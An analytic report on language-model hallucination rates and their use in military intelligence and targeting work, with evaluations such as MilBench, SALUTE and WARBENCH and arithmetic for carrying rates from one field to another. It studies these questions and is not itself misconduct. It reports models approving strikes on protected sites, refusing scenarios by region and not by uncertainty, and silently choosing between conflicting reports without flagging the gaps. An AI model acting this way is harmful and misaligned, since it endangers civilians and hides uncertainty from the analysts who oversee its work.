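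Newer models have reduced the total. In OpenAI's chart, incorrect claims fell from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for GPT-5-thinking, with web search available to both. Correct claims per answer fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so the drop in errors did not come mainly from writing less. GPT-5-thinking must have searched better, read better or left out more doubtful claims, but the chart does not separate these. Better reading is the most plausible explanation, because step-by-step reasoning also improved letter counting. Better models also write better queries, which should reduce the number of wrong documents they retrieve. No model can retrieve a document that is missing from the collection, so improvement in those cases depends entirely on whether the model abstains.

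### What newer models have changed

*AA-Omniscience* is useful for tracking progress because it counts abstentions separately. It has 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law and health. The table compares four models from the first edition (November 2025) with the leader on the current one, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The shares of false answers are calculated from the published accuracy and either the hallucination rate or the net score. The last column excludes partly correct answers.

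| Model | Correct | False | False ÷ questions not answered correctly | False ÷ answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), 2026 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 13% |

In a year, the chance that an answer from the leading model was false fell from nearly one in two to about one in eight. The improvement is probably greater, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new edition. It also seems to reflect real learning and not just memorisation of test questions, because across 86 models, scores on the published and secret questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

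When Fable 5.2 doesn't produce the right answer, it still gives a false one more than half the time. It does worse on this measure than Claude 4.1 Opus and much worse than Haiku. Most of the gain came from greater knowledge, which helps less on questions outside the training text.

Other developers have made different choices. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate on the current edition. They gave false answers to 4% of the questions they did not answer correctly, and therefore to at most 4% of all questions. Earlier in 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's published board was 17%, for Grok 4.20. A low rate of this kind does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third on the current edition at 8%. Jackson and colleagues had already found that larger models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently hallucinate less. OpenAI's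 explanation uses the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can simply decline to answer, while a model with a little knowledge must estimate how reliable its answer is.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also did well by abstaining. Its system card, the developer's report on the model's tests, describes a test with questions in 12 languages, based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the card, reports that the model had the lowest share of incorrect answers, at 12.1%, and tended to reply that it was unsure. The questions were designed to test rare facts, so the result is encouraging for work with obscure material.

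The results by field are less help to a buyer. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, Grok 4 in health and in science, and GPT-5.1 in business, so a single overall ranking would have misled a hospital or a bank. But Artificial Analysis scales the scores within each field from the worst model to the best. The scaled scores show which model does best in law, but they can't be used to compare how often models in general make errors in law and in health. Rerunning the test privately wouldn't provide that comparison either, because the 600 published questions include only about 14 per topic, and Jackson and colleagues warn against using them for single fields.

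System cards from 2026 provide limited evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that on launch day OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra's score on its internal hallucination benchmark from 4.2% to 2%, and its predecessor's from 12.2% to 9.4%, and then changed both back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told her that the system card did not give the number of test items. Astra hallucinated less on the benchmark than its predecessor in both versions, but a figure that can halve within hours is too unstable to base a purchase on. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also records that OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, the medical test, because of a misconfiguration.

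Rates have clearly fallen on closed-book questions and on everyday questions with web search, but the evidence of improvement is much weaker for niche questions. On the hard test by Fan and colleagues, the best set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. In the 2026 study of intensive care, more than a quarter of the references that models gave did not exist. Developers have since replaced the models used in both tests, so current rates may well be lower.

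### Which causes a better model removes

Researchers usually sort the causes of hallucination by where they arise. Cossio divides them into training data, the model and the prompt, and *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* contrasts misleading prompts with faults inside the model. For someone choosing a tool, the training data comes with the model, and the job determines the documents. Most of the causes then depend partly on the model and partly on the job.

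| Cause | Depends on the model | Depends on the material and the question |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | How much it learned in training | How obscure, local or recent the facts are |
| Guessing | How sure it must be before it answers | How often the answer is unavailable |
| Pressure to be definite | How readily it expresses doubt | How precise an answer the user demands |
| Longer answers | Its error rate per statement and its usual length | How many facts the task requires |
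| False premises | How readily it challenges the user | How often questions and files contain plausible falsehoods |
| No document found | Whether it then abstains | Whether the document exists and is in the collection |
| Wrong document found | How well it writes queries and judges relevance | How many similar names and outdated versions there are |
| Misreading | How well it reads | How often the text reports claims that it then rejects |

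A new release can improve everything in the middle column, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it often improves much of it, but the right-hand column stays the same. Of the causes, developers have the most direct control over a model's willingness to guess. The gap between 4% for Gemini 4 and about 57% for Fable 5.2 suggests that leading developers still make very different choices about it.

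## Intelligence and targeting tasks, and what tests on them have found

Military tasks differ from one another at least as much as law differs from medicine. The analyst using the contractor's tool wants a summary of the night's intercepts and an opinion on whether a building is still a command post. The intercepts contain everything needed for the summary but may contain nothing that settles the question about the building, so no single hallucination rate could cover both requests.

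### Five tasks and their civilian counterparts

Johansson and Riihonen sorted the military uses Copilot suggested to them into summarising, generating new material, analysing and predicting, and surveillance with immediate reactions. Grouping these uses by what someone could check an answer against is more useful for predicting errors.

| Task | Closest legal or clinical task | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
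| Answering a question about doctrine or equipment | Stating a settled legal rule, or sitting a medical licensing examination | Much of an army's own doctrine is public and stable, but facts about an enemy's equipment may be secret or new |
| Summarising reports | Writing a note from a consultation | A patient usually tries to tell the truth, while a source may be lying |
| Identifying a cargo, person or site from fragments | Diagnosing a patient from an incomplete chart | A doctor can order another test, while a smuggler hides the evidence |
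| Judging intentions | Predicting how a court will rule | The court will publish its ruling, while an adversary may not have decided yet and may never reveal the decision |
| Proposing or describing a target | Screening healthy people for a rare disease | A second test normally comes before treatment, and the patient cooperates with it |

The comparison with law and medicine gets weaker further down the table. A question about the US Army's own doctrine is much like a question about a legal rule, because a public document contains the answer. A question about intentions may not have an answer yet.

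Writers disagree about how much this matters. Caballero and Jenkins (2024), in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, argue that nearly every civilian activity has a national security counterpart, so a model developed for one can be adapted for the other. They see the main change as the stakes, since a hallucination in a summary could be catastrophic if senior commanders rely on it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton student paper, argues that intelligence work differs from ordinary use in more than its stakes, because the tendencies of language models conflict with what the work needs. Caballero and Jenkins seem right about the first two rows of the table, and *Trust but Verify* about the last three, where the evidence itself is different.

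A single product can perform most of the tasks in the table. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains how the Pentagon's targeting software divides the work. Image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around each. Language models let analysts ask questions about the results in ordinary English, search thousands of detections for patterns over time, and help interpret an adversary's intent and work out courses of action. If an image-recognition model labels a bus as a missile launcher, the language model receives the wrong label in its prompt and will probably repeat it.

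CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. An unnamed official credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS gives no error rates for either.

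### Why naming a target is a search for rare cases

In the legal tests, someone had already chosen the case to ask about, whereas a search for targets starts with everything a sensor detects, almost none of which is a target.

Suppose 10,000 ships pass through a strait in a year and 10 of them carry illicit cargo. A tool reads the documents and messages about each ship and reports the suspicious ones. It detects 90% of the illicit cargoes, so it reports 9 of those 10 ships. It also wrongly reports 1% of the 9,990 innocent ships, or about 100. Of the roughly 109 ships it reports, 9 carry illicit cargo, or about 8%.

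In general, let b be the share of ships that carry illicit cargo, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent ships that the tool reports. The share of reports that are right is then

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and changes the other numbers.

| Ships examined | With illicit cargo | False-alarm rate | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
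|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 100 | 20 | 1% | 18 | 0.8 | 96% |

In the last row, the analyst uses the same tool as in the first row but asks only about ships that an informant has already named. Nearly all of the tool's reports are now right, because a fifth of these ships carry illicit cargo. A better detection rate would hardly help in the first row, where only 9% of the reports would be right even if the tool caught all 10 illicit cargoes.

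Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what the navy does with the reports. If it inspects every reported ship, it finds 9 of the 10 smugglers with 109 inspections instead of 10,000, which is an excellent result. Firing on the reported ships would be disastrous, because 100 of the 109 are not smugglers.

A hallucination rate from question answering can't replace the false-alarm rate in this calculation. If each ship counted as one question ("Is the cargo illicit?"), the tool would give about 101 false answers out of 10,000, including the smuggler it missed. Its hallucination rate would be 1%, lower than any legal research tool has achieved, but 92% of its reports of illicit cargo would be false. A tool that always answered "no" would have a hallucination rate of 0.1% and find no smugglers.

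The share of reports that are right also depends on the kind of error. Suppose a tool describes each ship's cargo in a sentence and 17% of the descriptions are false, as with two of the legal tools. That is 1,700 ships. If one false description in a hundred calls an innocent cargo illicit, and the rest mistake one innocent cargo for another, such as wheat for maize, there are 17 false alarms. If half of the false descriptions call an innocent cargo illicit, there are 850. With 9 true reports, 35% of the reports are right in the first case and 1% in the second, although the hallucination rate is the same.

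A tester has to run a tool on many innocent cases to measure its false-alarm rate. A hundred is too few, because a tool with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 37% chance of raising no false alarms on 100 innocent ships, which would make it look perfect.

### Figures for systems that are not language models

The best-known error rates in military AI come from software other than language models, such as Maven's image recognition. A week after its combat trials began, Maven could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Bloomberg later reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. The tests probably used different objects and pictures, so the lower figure doesn't mean the software got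 worse.

The tank figures look like detection rates, d in the formula. They do not include how often the software marked a tank where there was none, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of its yellow boxes were right. They also have little bearing on language models, because snow hides a tank from a camera but does not obscure an intercepted message.

Israel's Lavender, also not a chatbot, rates how likely each person is to belong to an armed group. Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said a manual check of several hundred of those people found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

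If the officers' account is accurate, the 90% is the share of marked people who were marked correctly, not a detection rate. About 3,700 people would then have been wrongly marked if the sample was typical. Abraham wrote that the system covered most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so the false-alarm rate would be about 0.2%, which looks excellent by itself. The 90% also depends on who counts as a member of an armed group and on how well the people checking could identify one. Lavender's 10% error rate and chatbots' hallucination rates measure different things, though press articles sometimes compare them. Lavender's errors concern people whom the software had singled out from a population, while a chatbot's hallucination rate covers whatever users or testers asked.

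### Tests of military knowledge

Most published tests of language models on military subjects cover doctrine. Doctrine questions are the easiest to write because the answers are in a manual.

The US Army built an early military language model after an open model called T0 had trouble with Army jargon during a large exercise. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes how the Army's Research and Analysis Center trained its own models, named TRACLM, on more than 4,300 unclassified publications. For the third version, the team used a larger model to turn the publications into about 500,000 questions and answers, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these and on general examples.

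They built MilBench to measure the result. Four of its military tasks have 10,000 items each and test how well a model handles military text, for example by asking which word is missing from a sentence or whether one sentence follows another. The fifth consists of 577 multiple-choice questions from courses at West Point and the Army's staff college. On these questions the three versions of TRACLM scored 31%, 58% and 70%. Meta's general-purpose Llama 3, which is about the same size as the third version, scored 73% without any Army training. The three-point gap could be chance, but there is no sign that the Army training gave TRACLM an advantage on the exam. TRACLM did better than Llama 3 on the missing-word and next-sentence tasks.

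MilBench can't measure fabrication, because a model can only pick a wrong letter, not invent a regulation. The software takes the model's five most probable next tokens, discards any that are not valid options, and records the most probable one left. If the top token was the start of "I don't know", the software may record the second or third most probable token as the model's answer.

Ruiz and Sell also print some conversations, and these do contain hallucinations. When asked for the Army's eight principles of sustainment (its term for supply and support), a general model called Zephyr listed "Facilities" and "Partnerships" among them. It then described Class III and Class V supplies as consumables and repair parts, when they are fuel and ammunition. TRACLM got the supply classes and seven of the eight principles right, but it listed "Awareness" where the Army's sustainment manual, ADP 4-0,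 has "integration". A single plausible substitution like this is easy to miss, and Ruiz and Sell, who built the model, credit it with "perfect recall" of the eight principles.

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-5 with an adapted version of OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b on questions that the models answered in their own words. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which made the adapted model and builds models for laptops and other devices without a network connection. They used four sets of questions: 180 on infantry and other combat arms, 446 for combat medics, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military knowledge. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber set from scratch. AI helped to write the other three, and three Army officers vetted them. Another language model graded the answers against the official ones.

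Of these tests, the combat medic set comes closest to linking the clinical measurements with military use. EdgeRunner's small model also compared least well with GPT-5 on this set. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 was clearly better on the medic questions, while EdgeRunner's model was clearly better on combat arms and general military knowledge. A great deal of public text covers medicine, so a large general model has probably learned more of it than a small one can hold, whereas few people outside the armed forces write about infantry tactics.

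Outsiders cannot calculate a hallucination rate from these results because FitzGerald and colleagues withhold the absolute scores. They report that their model's error on the medic set was 32% higher than GPT-5's when both used medium reasoning. That could mean 1.3 wrong answers per hundred against 1, or about 40 against 30. The difference at that setting could also be due to chance. The company keeps the questions secret for national security reasons, but says that US military staff and civil servants may ask to audit them. An audit would be useful because the company made both the product and the test.

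*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a project of two Korean universities and the arms company Hanwha Systems, does publish absolute scores. Park and colleagues generated questions from US doctrine and ten years of defence news, then used GPT-5 to discard the bad ones. This left 973 multiple-choice questions and 2,638 that require a written answer. Another model graded the written answers for correctness on a five-point scale, which Park and colleagues converted to 0–100. Salute-LLM is their own model.

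| Model | Multiple choice, share right | Written answers, correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 73 |
| Salute-LLM | 86% | 61 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 78% | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 47 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 63% | 59 |

An answer with one small mistake still earns most of the points, so a correctness score of 73 does not mean that 73% of the answers were true. Even so, the two columns give reason to doubt that multiple-choice tests are a good guide to use. Tulu came last on multiple choice, but its written answers scored higher for correctness than those of Ministral and Llama. Analysts don't get four options to choose from, so a buyer who relied on an exam like the one in MilBench could have chosen the worse tool for them.

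All of SALUTE's material is public, and most of it is American. Five practitioners from a defence company checked 400 of the questions and passed them all, though a question could fail one criterion and still pass. GPT-5 came first on questions it had helped to choose, which may have favoured it. Newer models have done far better than GPT-5 on the general closed-book tests, and they should also do better on doctrine from public manuals.

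### Summaries and situation reports

Summarising is the best understood of the five tasks in civilian work, and one recent study tested it in a setting close to a military one. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 261 situation reports by language models with 121 by humanitarian organisations on five disasters, including Cyclone Idai in 2019 and two hurricanes in 2017. A situation report is a dated account of needs, actions and key figures that helps people coordinate a response. Two DeepSeek models wrote the 261 reports from social media posts, using at most 400 posts per day.

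The reports looked complete. Kumar scored each one on how well it covered 15 topics that professionals include, such as casualties, displacement and food. On Cyclone Idai, the grading model that agreed best with Kumar's own marking gave the best set-up 0.827 and the professionals 0.821, but three other grading models scored the professionals higher.

The reports were much weaker on numbers. For Idai and the two hurricanes, the models' reports contained only 5 to 11% of the figures in official reports of the same day. For deaths, injuries and missing people, the share ranged from 13 to 52%. The models mostly did not fabricate figures, as 85 to 90% of those they gave also appeared in that day's posts. When Kumar checked 25 of these matches by hand, 24 were genuine. Most of the official figures never appeared in the posts, so a better model could not have found them there.

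A test that counted hallucinations by comparing these reports with the prompt would probably have scored them well. The remaining 10 to 15% of the figures may include inventions, but simple pattern-matching software did the comparison, so they may also include sums, rounded numbers and figures in another format. The models' reports also stated their date and source less often than the professional ones. An analyst needs both to decide how far to trust a figure, and can check whether they are present without knowing any right answers.

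Traceability is one of the standards that US intelligence agencies set for their analysis. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit proposes that researchers study how to verify that a model's summaries meet these standards, which suggests that the unit had no satisfactory method.

Some systems already do well on the narrower task of citing sources. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on intelligence from public sources, mentions one whose reports had a citation accuracy of 96%. The review distinguishes drafting a report from producing verified intelligence, and finds that most of the research stops at the draft. In one evaluation it describes, models could write structured drafts for the early stages of a cyberattack investigation (the second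 row of the table), but none produced a final report identifying who was behind a complex attack that analysts would accept (the third row).

In another test, models checked statements instead of writing them. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, gave systems claims about reports by RAND, the research organisation where they work, or about similar policy documents, and asked how faithful each claim was to its source. The systems had to choose from six categories, including unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies and conflicting opinions, and were right 48 to 54% of the time. A random guess would be right about 17% of the time if the categories were equally common. The result is preliminary and covers basic set-ups, but it is a warning to anyone who plans to have one model check another's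 intelligence summaries, because a claim that is partly inaccurate is harder to classify than one that is simply false.

### Intentions and decisions

To test judgments about intentions, researchers usually have to use historical cases, for which someone has at least recorded an answer. Andrew Keith, in a 2025 thesis summarised by Air University, had ChatGPT and DeepSeek classify the political objectives of past wars. They agreed with a human research team in 60% and 53% of cases, respectively. The models sometimes gave too little weight to the defence of territory, for example. Two teams of historians would also disagree about some wars, so these figures are not hallucination rates and should be compared with the rate at which two such teams would agree. But past wars should be easier to judge than current intentions, because historians have had years to study them and the models were probably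 trained on their work.

Judging intentions from current reports also requires working out the order of events, such as whether the fuel trucks arrived before or after the exercise was announced. *Testing Time*, from NSPDI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, tested 13 models on describing how measurements change over time and found that many had difficulty.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, came closest to the last row of the table. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models what to do. A plan could earn up to three points for choosing the right targets, three for assigning suitable forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own side. The decision quality score is the total divided by ten. Military law experts wrote checklists for breaches of the laws of war, and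 three language models marked the plans. On a sample of 27 scenarios, models marking with the checklists agreed with human experts 89% of the time on whether a plan was lawful, compared with 71% without them.

With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest decision quality, at 0.84, and complied with the law at 92% of the points where a rule applied. Three small models that could run on a laptop complied at only 31 to 39% of those points, and often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. When Li and colleagues compressed the small models further to save memory, compliance fell to between 8 and 15%. These results matter for products like EdgeRunner's, but WARBENCH did not test EdgeRunner's model, which is several times larger than these three.

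The models also refused between 1% and 18% of the scenarios, but apparently not because of uncertainty. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was similar. An analyst should therefore not judge a model's confidence by whether it answers or refuses a military question.

To imitate the fog of war, Li and colleagues deleted a share of the sentences in each scenario. Claude's decision quality fell only slightly, to 0.82, with a fifth of the information missing, then to 0.74 with two fifths missing and 0.52 with three fifths missing. In a separate run, they replaced facts with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. Claude scored 0.48 with two fifths of the information contradicted, far below the 0.74 it scored with the same share missing.

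Part of this decline was unavoidable, because nobody can choose the right target if the sentence describing it is gone. Li and colleagues do not report how well officers would have done with the same damaged scenarios. The marking scheme gives points for targets, forces, timing and protection, but none for asking for more information, so it rewards guessing much as ordinary tests of factual knowledge do. Three of the nine models tested were also the markers, so they helped to grade their own plans. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, and the developers of the three commercial models have since released better ones.

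The models' answers are more informative here than their scores. When much of the scenario was missing, the models did not become more cautious or ask for clarification. If the scenario still gave troop numbers but not the terrain or the position of civilians, they often based the whole plan on the troop numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. WARBENCH does not count invented facts, and a plan based on only one of the reports may contain none. But someone reading the plan would not learn that the other report existed, and if an adversary had planted the report the model used, the deception would have worked.

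## How far a rate measured in one field predicts another

An analyst who hears that the contractor's tool gave a false answer to one legal question in six could make three predictions about her own work. She could predict the level of error, expecting about one false answer in six on her own questions. She could predict the ranking, expecting the tool to beat a rival on intercepts if it beat that rival in the legal test. She could also predict the kind of error, expecting the tool to misread real reports more often than it invents them, because legal tools misread real cases more often than they invent them. Any of these predictions can hold while the others fail. For example, the tool could beat its rival on intercepts but give false answers to far more than one question in six.

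### Working out the level from the task mix

The level is the hardest of the three to predict, but there is a simple method for it. Split the analyst's work into kinds of question, numbered k. Let w_k be the share of her questions that are of kind k, and r_k the tool's hallucination rate on that kind. The overall rate is

R = Σ w_k r_k

The formula works only if someone has measured the tool's rate on every kind of question in her work and each rate is the same in her setting as in the test. The rates must also measure the same thing, since an average of a rate per answer and a rate per statement is meaningless.

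The mix of tasks can greatly change the hallucination rate even within one field. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) had a law graduate check the statutes and precedents that o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus mentioned in their exam answers. The models hallucinated 66.9% of the precedents and 14.8% of the statutes. At those rates, 20% of all mentions would be hallucinated if one in ten were a precedent, and 56% if eight in ten were. A lawyer in a country that relies mainly on statutes could therefore see a much lower rate from the same model than a lawyer in a country that relies mainly on precedents.

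Demographers have reweighted rates in this way for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when it is legitimate. They call a result transportable if researchers can calculate what it would be in a new population from the original experiment plus observations of the new population. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can weight the Los Angeles effects by New York's ages:

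P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the star marks New York. do(x) means that the researchers assign the treatment x instead of letting people choose it. For a language model, kinds of question replace age groups, and running the tool replaces the treatment.

Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that the trial recorded people's skill in the language instead of their age. Language skill doesn't influence the treatment's effect, but it is related to age. If New Yorkers with a given level of skill tend to be older than Angelenos with the same level, the effect at that level will differ between the cities, and reweighting by skill will give the wrong answer.

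Legal and military questions that ask for the same kind of answer can have very different hallucination rates. "Who wrote this opinion?" and "Who commands this unit?" both ask for a name. Suppose a tool hallucinates on 5% of questions about well-documented people and 50% of questions about obscure ones. If 80% of the people in the legal test are well documented, its rate there is 14%. If only 20% of the commanders are, its rate on the military questions is 41%. A buyer who matched the questions by their wording would predict 14% for the military questions, and would have to account for how obscure the people are to predict 41%.

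Some evidence suggests that a question's obscurity predicts hallucination better than its subject does. Fan and colleagues gave models 350 short questions on arts, geography, history, research and science, and hallucination did not seem to depend on the subject. The arts and research questions used the same templates for real and invented items. On these, the models hallucinated more about little-known real works than about invented ones, on which they were more likely to abstain.

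Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers readily list threats to generalising a result but rarely state the assumptions that would permit it. A contractor who quotes a military buyer a hallucination rate measured in law is assuming that the rate carries over to military use, and the buyer can ask which kinds of question that assumption covers.

### When part of the work resembles nothing measured

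Military work will usually include kinds of questions that no one has tested, but the formula still gives limits on the overall rate. Suppose 60% of the analyst's questions resemble ones on which the tool has a 20% hallucination rate, and the other 40% resemble nothing that anyone has tested. The tested part contributes 0.6 × 20% = 12 percentage points. The untested part contributes nothing if the tool always gets those questions right, and 40 points if it always gets them wrong. The overall rate is therefore between 12% and 52%.

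In general, if u is the unmeasured share of the work, the overall rate lies between

Σ w_k r_k and Σ w_k r_k + u

where the sum covers only the measured kinds. The gap between the limits is always u, however accurate the tool is on the rest. If a new model cuts the measured rate from 20% to 5%, the range moves from 12–52% to 3–43%, and it is still 40 points wide. If testers instead measure half of the unmeasured work and find a rate of 30% there, the range for the original tool narrows to 18–38%. For this buyer, a modest test of the unfamiliar questions would reduce the uncertainty more than a much better model would.

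These limits also hold only if the 20% is exact. If it came from 200 questions, its 95% interval is about 15–26%, which widens the limits to roughly 9–56%.

The upper limit is pessimistic, since nobody expects a usable tool to be wrong on every unfamiliar question. To lower it, the buyer has to make an assumption about untested questions, usually that they resemble the tested ones.

### Do legal rates predict medical rates?

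Researchers can test that assumption in civilian fields, because the same models have been tested in several of them. Fan and colleagues published hallucination rates in law, medicine, research and coding for 15 models without web search. They measured the rate as a share of claims in the first three fields and as a share of whole answers in coding. The correlations below can range from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rates in two fields lie on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

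| Fields | Correlation across 15 models | Average gap between the two rates |
|---|---|---|
| Law and medicine | 0.83 | 32 points |
| Law and research | 0.91 | 33 points |
| Medicine and research | 0.95 | 2 points |
| Law and coding | 0.79 | not comparable |

The models ranked similarly in law and medicine. In 90 of the 105 possible pairs, the model with the lower hallucination rate in law also had the lower rate in medicine. This held for 59 of the 63 pairs whose legal rates were at least ten percentage points apart, and for 31 of the 42 pairs whose rates were closer. A buyer could safely use the legal results to rule out weak models, but not to choose between two good ones.

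A model's hallucination rate in law was a poor estimate of its rate in medicine. The average rate was 55% in law and 88% in medicine, and all 15 models did worse in medicine, by 18 to 41 percentage points.

The gap between law and medicine may come more from the kind of question than from the subject. Fan and colleagues took most of their questions on law from the set by Magesh and colleagues, whose questions are largely about legal rules. They had a model write the medical questions from particular treatment guidelines and the research questions from particular papers. Medicine and research are different subjects, but their questions were written in much the same way, and their rates were within 7 points of each other for every model. This fits the idea that a rate carries over to another field when the kind of question stays the same. Two rates near 90% can't be far apart, which explains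 part of the closeness, but the rates were also close for the set-ups with web search, where they were much lower.

If some models have taken both tests, a buyer can correct for the gap. A straight line fitted to the 15 models predicts the medical rate from the legal one with a typical error of about 4 points:

medical rate ≈ 60% + 0.49 × legal rate

This correction fails when the set-up changes. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had a hallucination rate of 33.0% in law, from which the line predicts about 77% in medicine, but the actual rate was 29.2%. For GPT-5.2 with web search, the line predicts 78% in medicine, but the rate was 48.8%. Treatment guidelines are easy to find online, so search helped far more in medicine than in law. In military work, the benefit of retrieval would also depend on what the agency's own collection contains, and no civilian test can measure that.

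### Predicting one test score from others

Fifteen models is a small sample, but larger studies of other test scores suggest the same thing. An early one, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), compared how well image-recognition models did on data like their training data and on data that differed from it, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The two scores were strongly correlated across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. Such a strong correlation preserves the ranking of the models, even if they all do worse on the new data.

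Miller and colleagues also found that the correlation was weaker for some artificially altered images and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides in which the new slides come from a different hospital. A change of hospital may look minor, so it is hard to tell in advance which changes will alter a ranking.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 language model set-ups that had all taken the same 12 tests. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. A model's average score on the other 11 tests explained 77% of the variation in its scores on tests modelled on paid work. One of the 12, AA-Omniscience, penalises false answers, so the pattern is not limited to tests that ignore hallucination.

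Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Zhu found that the main factor behind the scores closely followed release dates, since newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, modeled underlying abilities separately from size and predicted scores outside the fitted data better than earlier methods did. According to Zhu, the average correlation between tests in Kearns's data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once the effect of size was removed. The 15 models in the comparison of law and medicine range from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the 0.83 must also reflect large models beating small ones. A buyer choosing between the current leading models can't rely on that difference.

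Some models are also exceptions. Jackson and colleagues found that models with high general ability did not reliably get a good net score on AA-Omniscience. MiniMax M2 did well on general tests but poorly on this one, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. The top model in law was also different from the top model in health.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 tests and found that two numbers per model captured most of the differences between models. One number roughly measures general ability, and the other separates models by the types of task they do best. When they hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points. When two models were at least five points apart on a test, the predictions ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

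A median error of 4.6 points is small for a test score of 60%, but it means a hallucination rate predicted at 5% could be nearly 10%. The errors also vary widely, with 90% prediction intervals about 27 points wide. Some scores are much easier to predict than others. Scores on two versions of LongFact, which measure hallucination on well-documented topics, had a correlation of 0.997. Scores on HealthBench, the test of health conversations, were among the hardest to predict from any other single test.

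Zeng and Papailiopoulos also removed all the other tests in the same category as the one they were predicting, such as the other mathematics tests. Their predictions did not get measurably worse. So a shared subject is not what makes one score a good predictor of another, which agrees with the results for medicine and research.

Their method can't replace a first military test, because it needs other models' scores on the test it is predicting. Each test in their main data had scores from at least eight models. But an agency that had already run its own secret test on eight or more models could use the method to estimate how a new one would do. In a trial on 27 newly released models, the method used five known scores per model to predict the others, with a median error of 4.8 points. This could at least help a department that wants models in service within 30 days of release decide which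 ones to test fully.

The method works poorly for models that are unlike any others, which may include models with special military training. EdgeRunner's small model scored lower than GPT-5 on the combat medic questions but higher on the combat arms questions, so a buyer relying on the medical result would have picked the lower-scoring model for combat arms.

### Which kinds of error carry over

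The mix of error types seems to carry over between fields better than the error rate does. In all three fields where Fan and colleagues checked citations, every model cited sources that did not support its claims far more often than it cited false sources or described sources wrongly. The legal research tools showed the same pattern.

On research questions, web search reduced bad references by a larger proportion than unsupported claims. The share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. In coding, too, the models misused functions more often than they named software packages that didn't exist.

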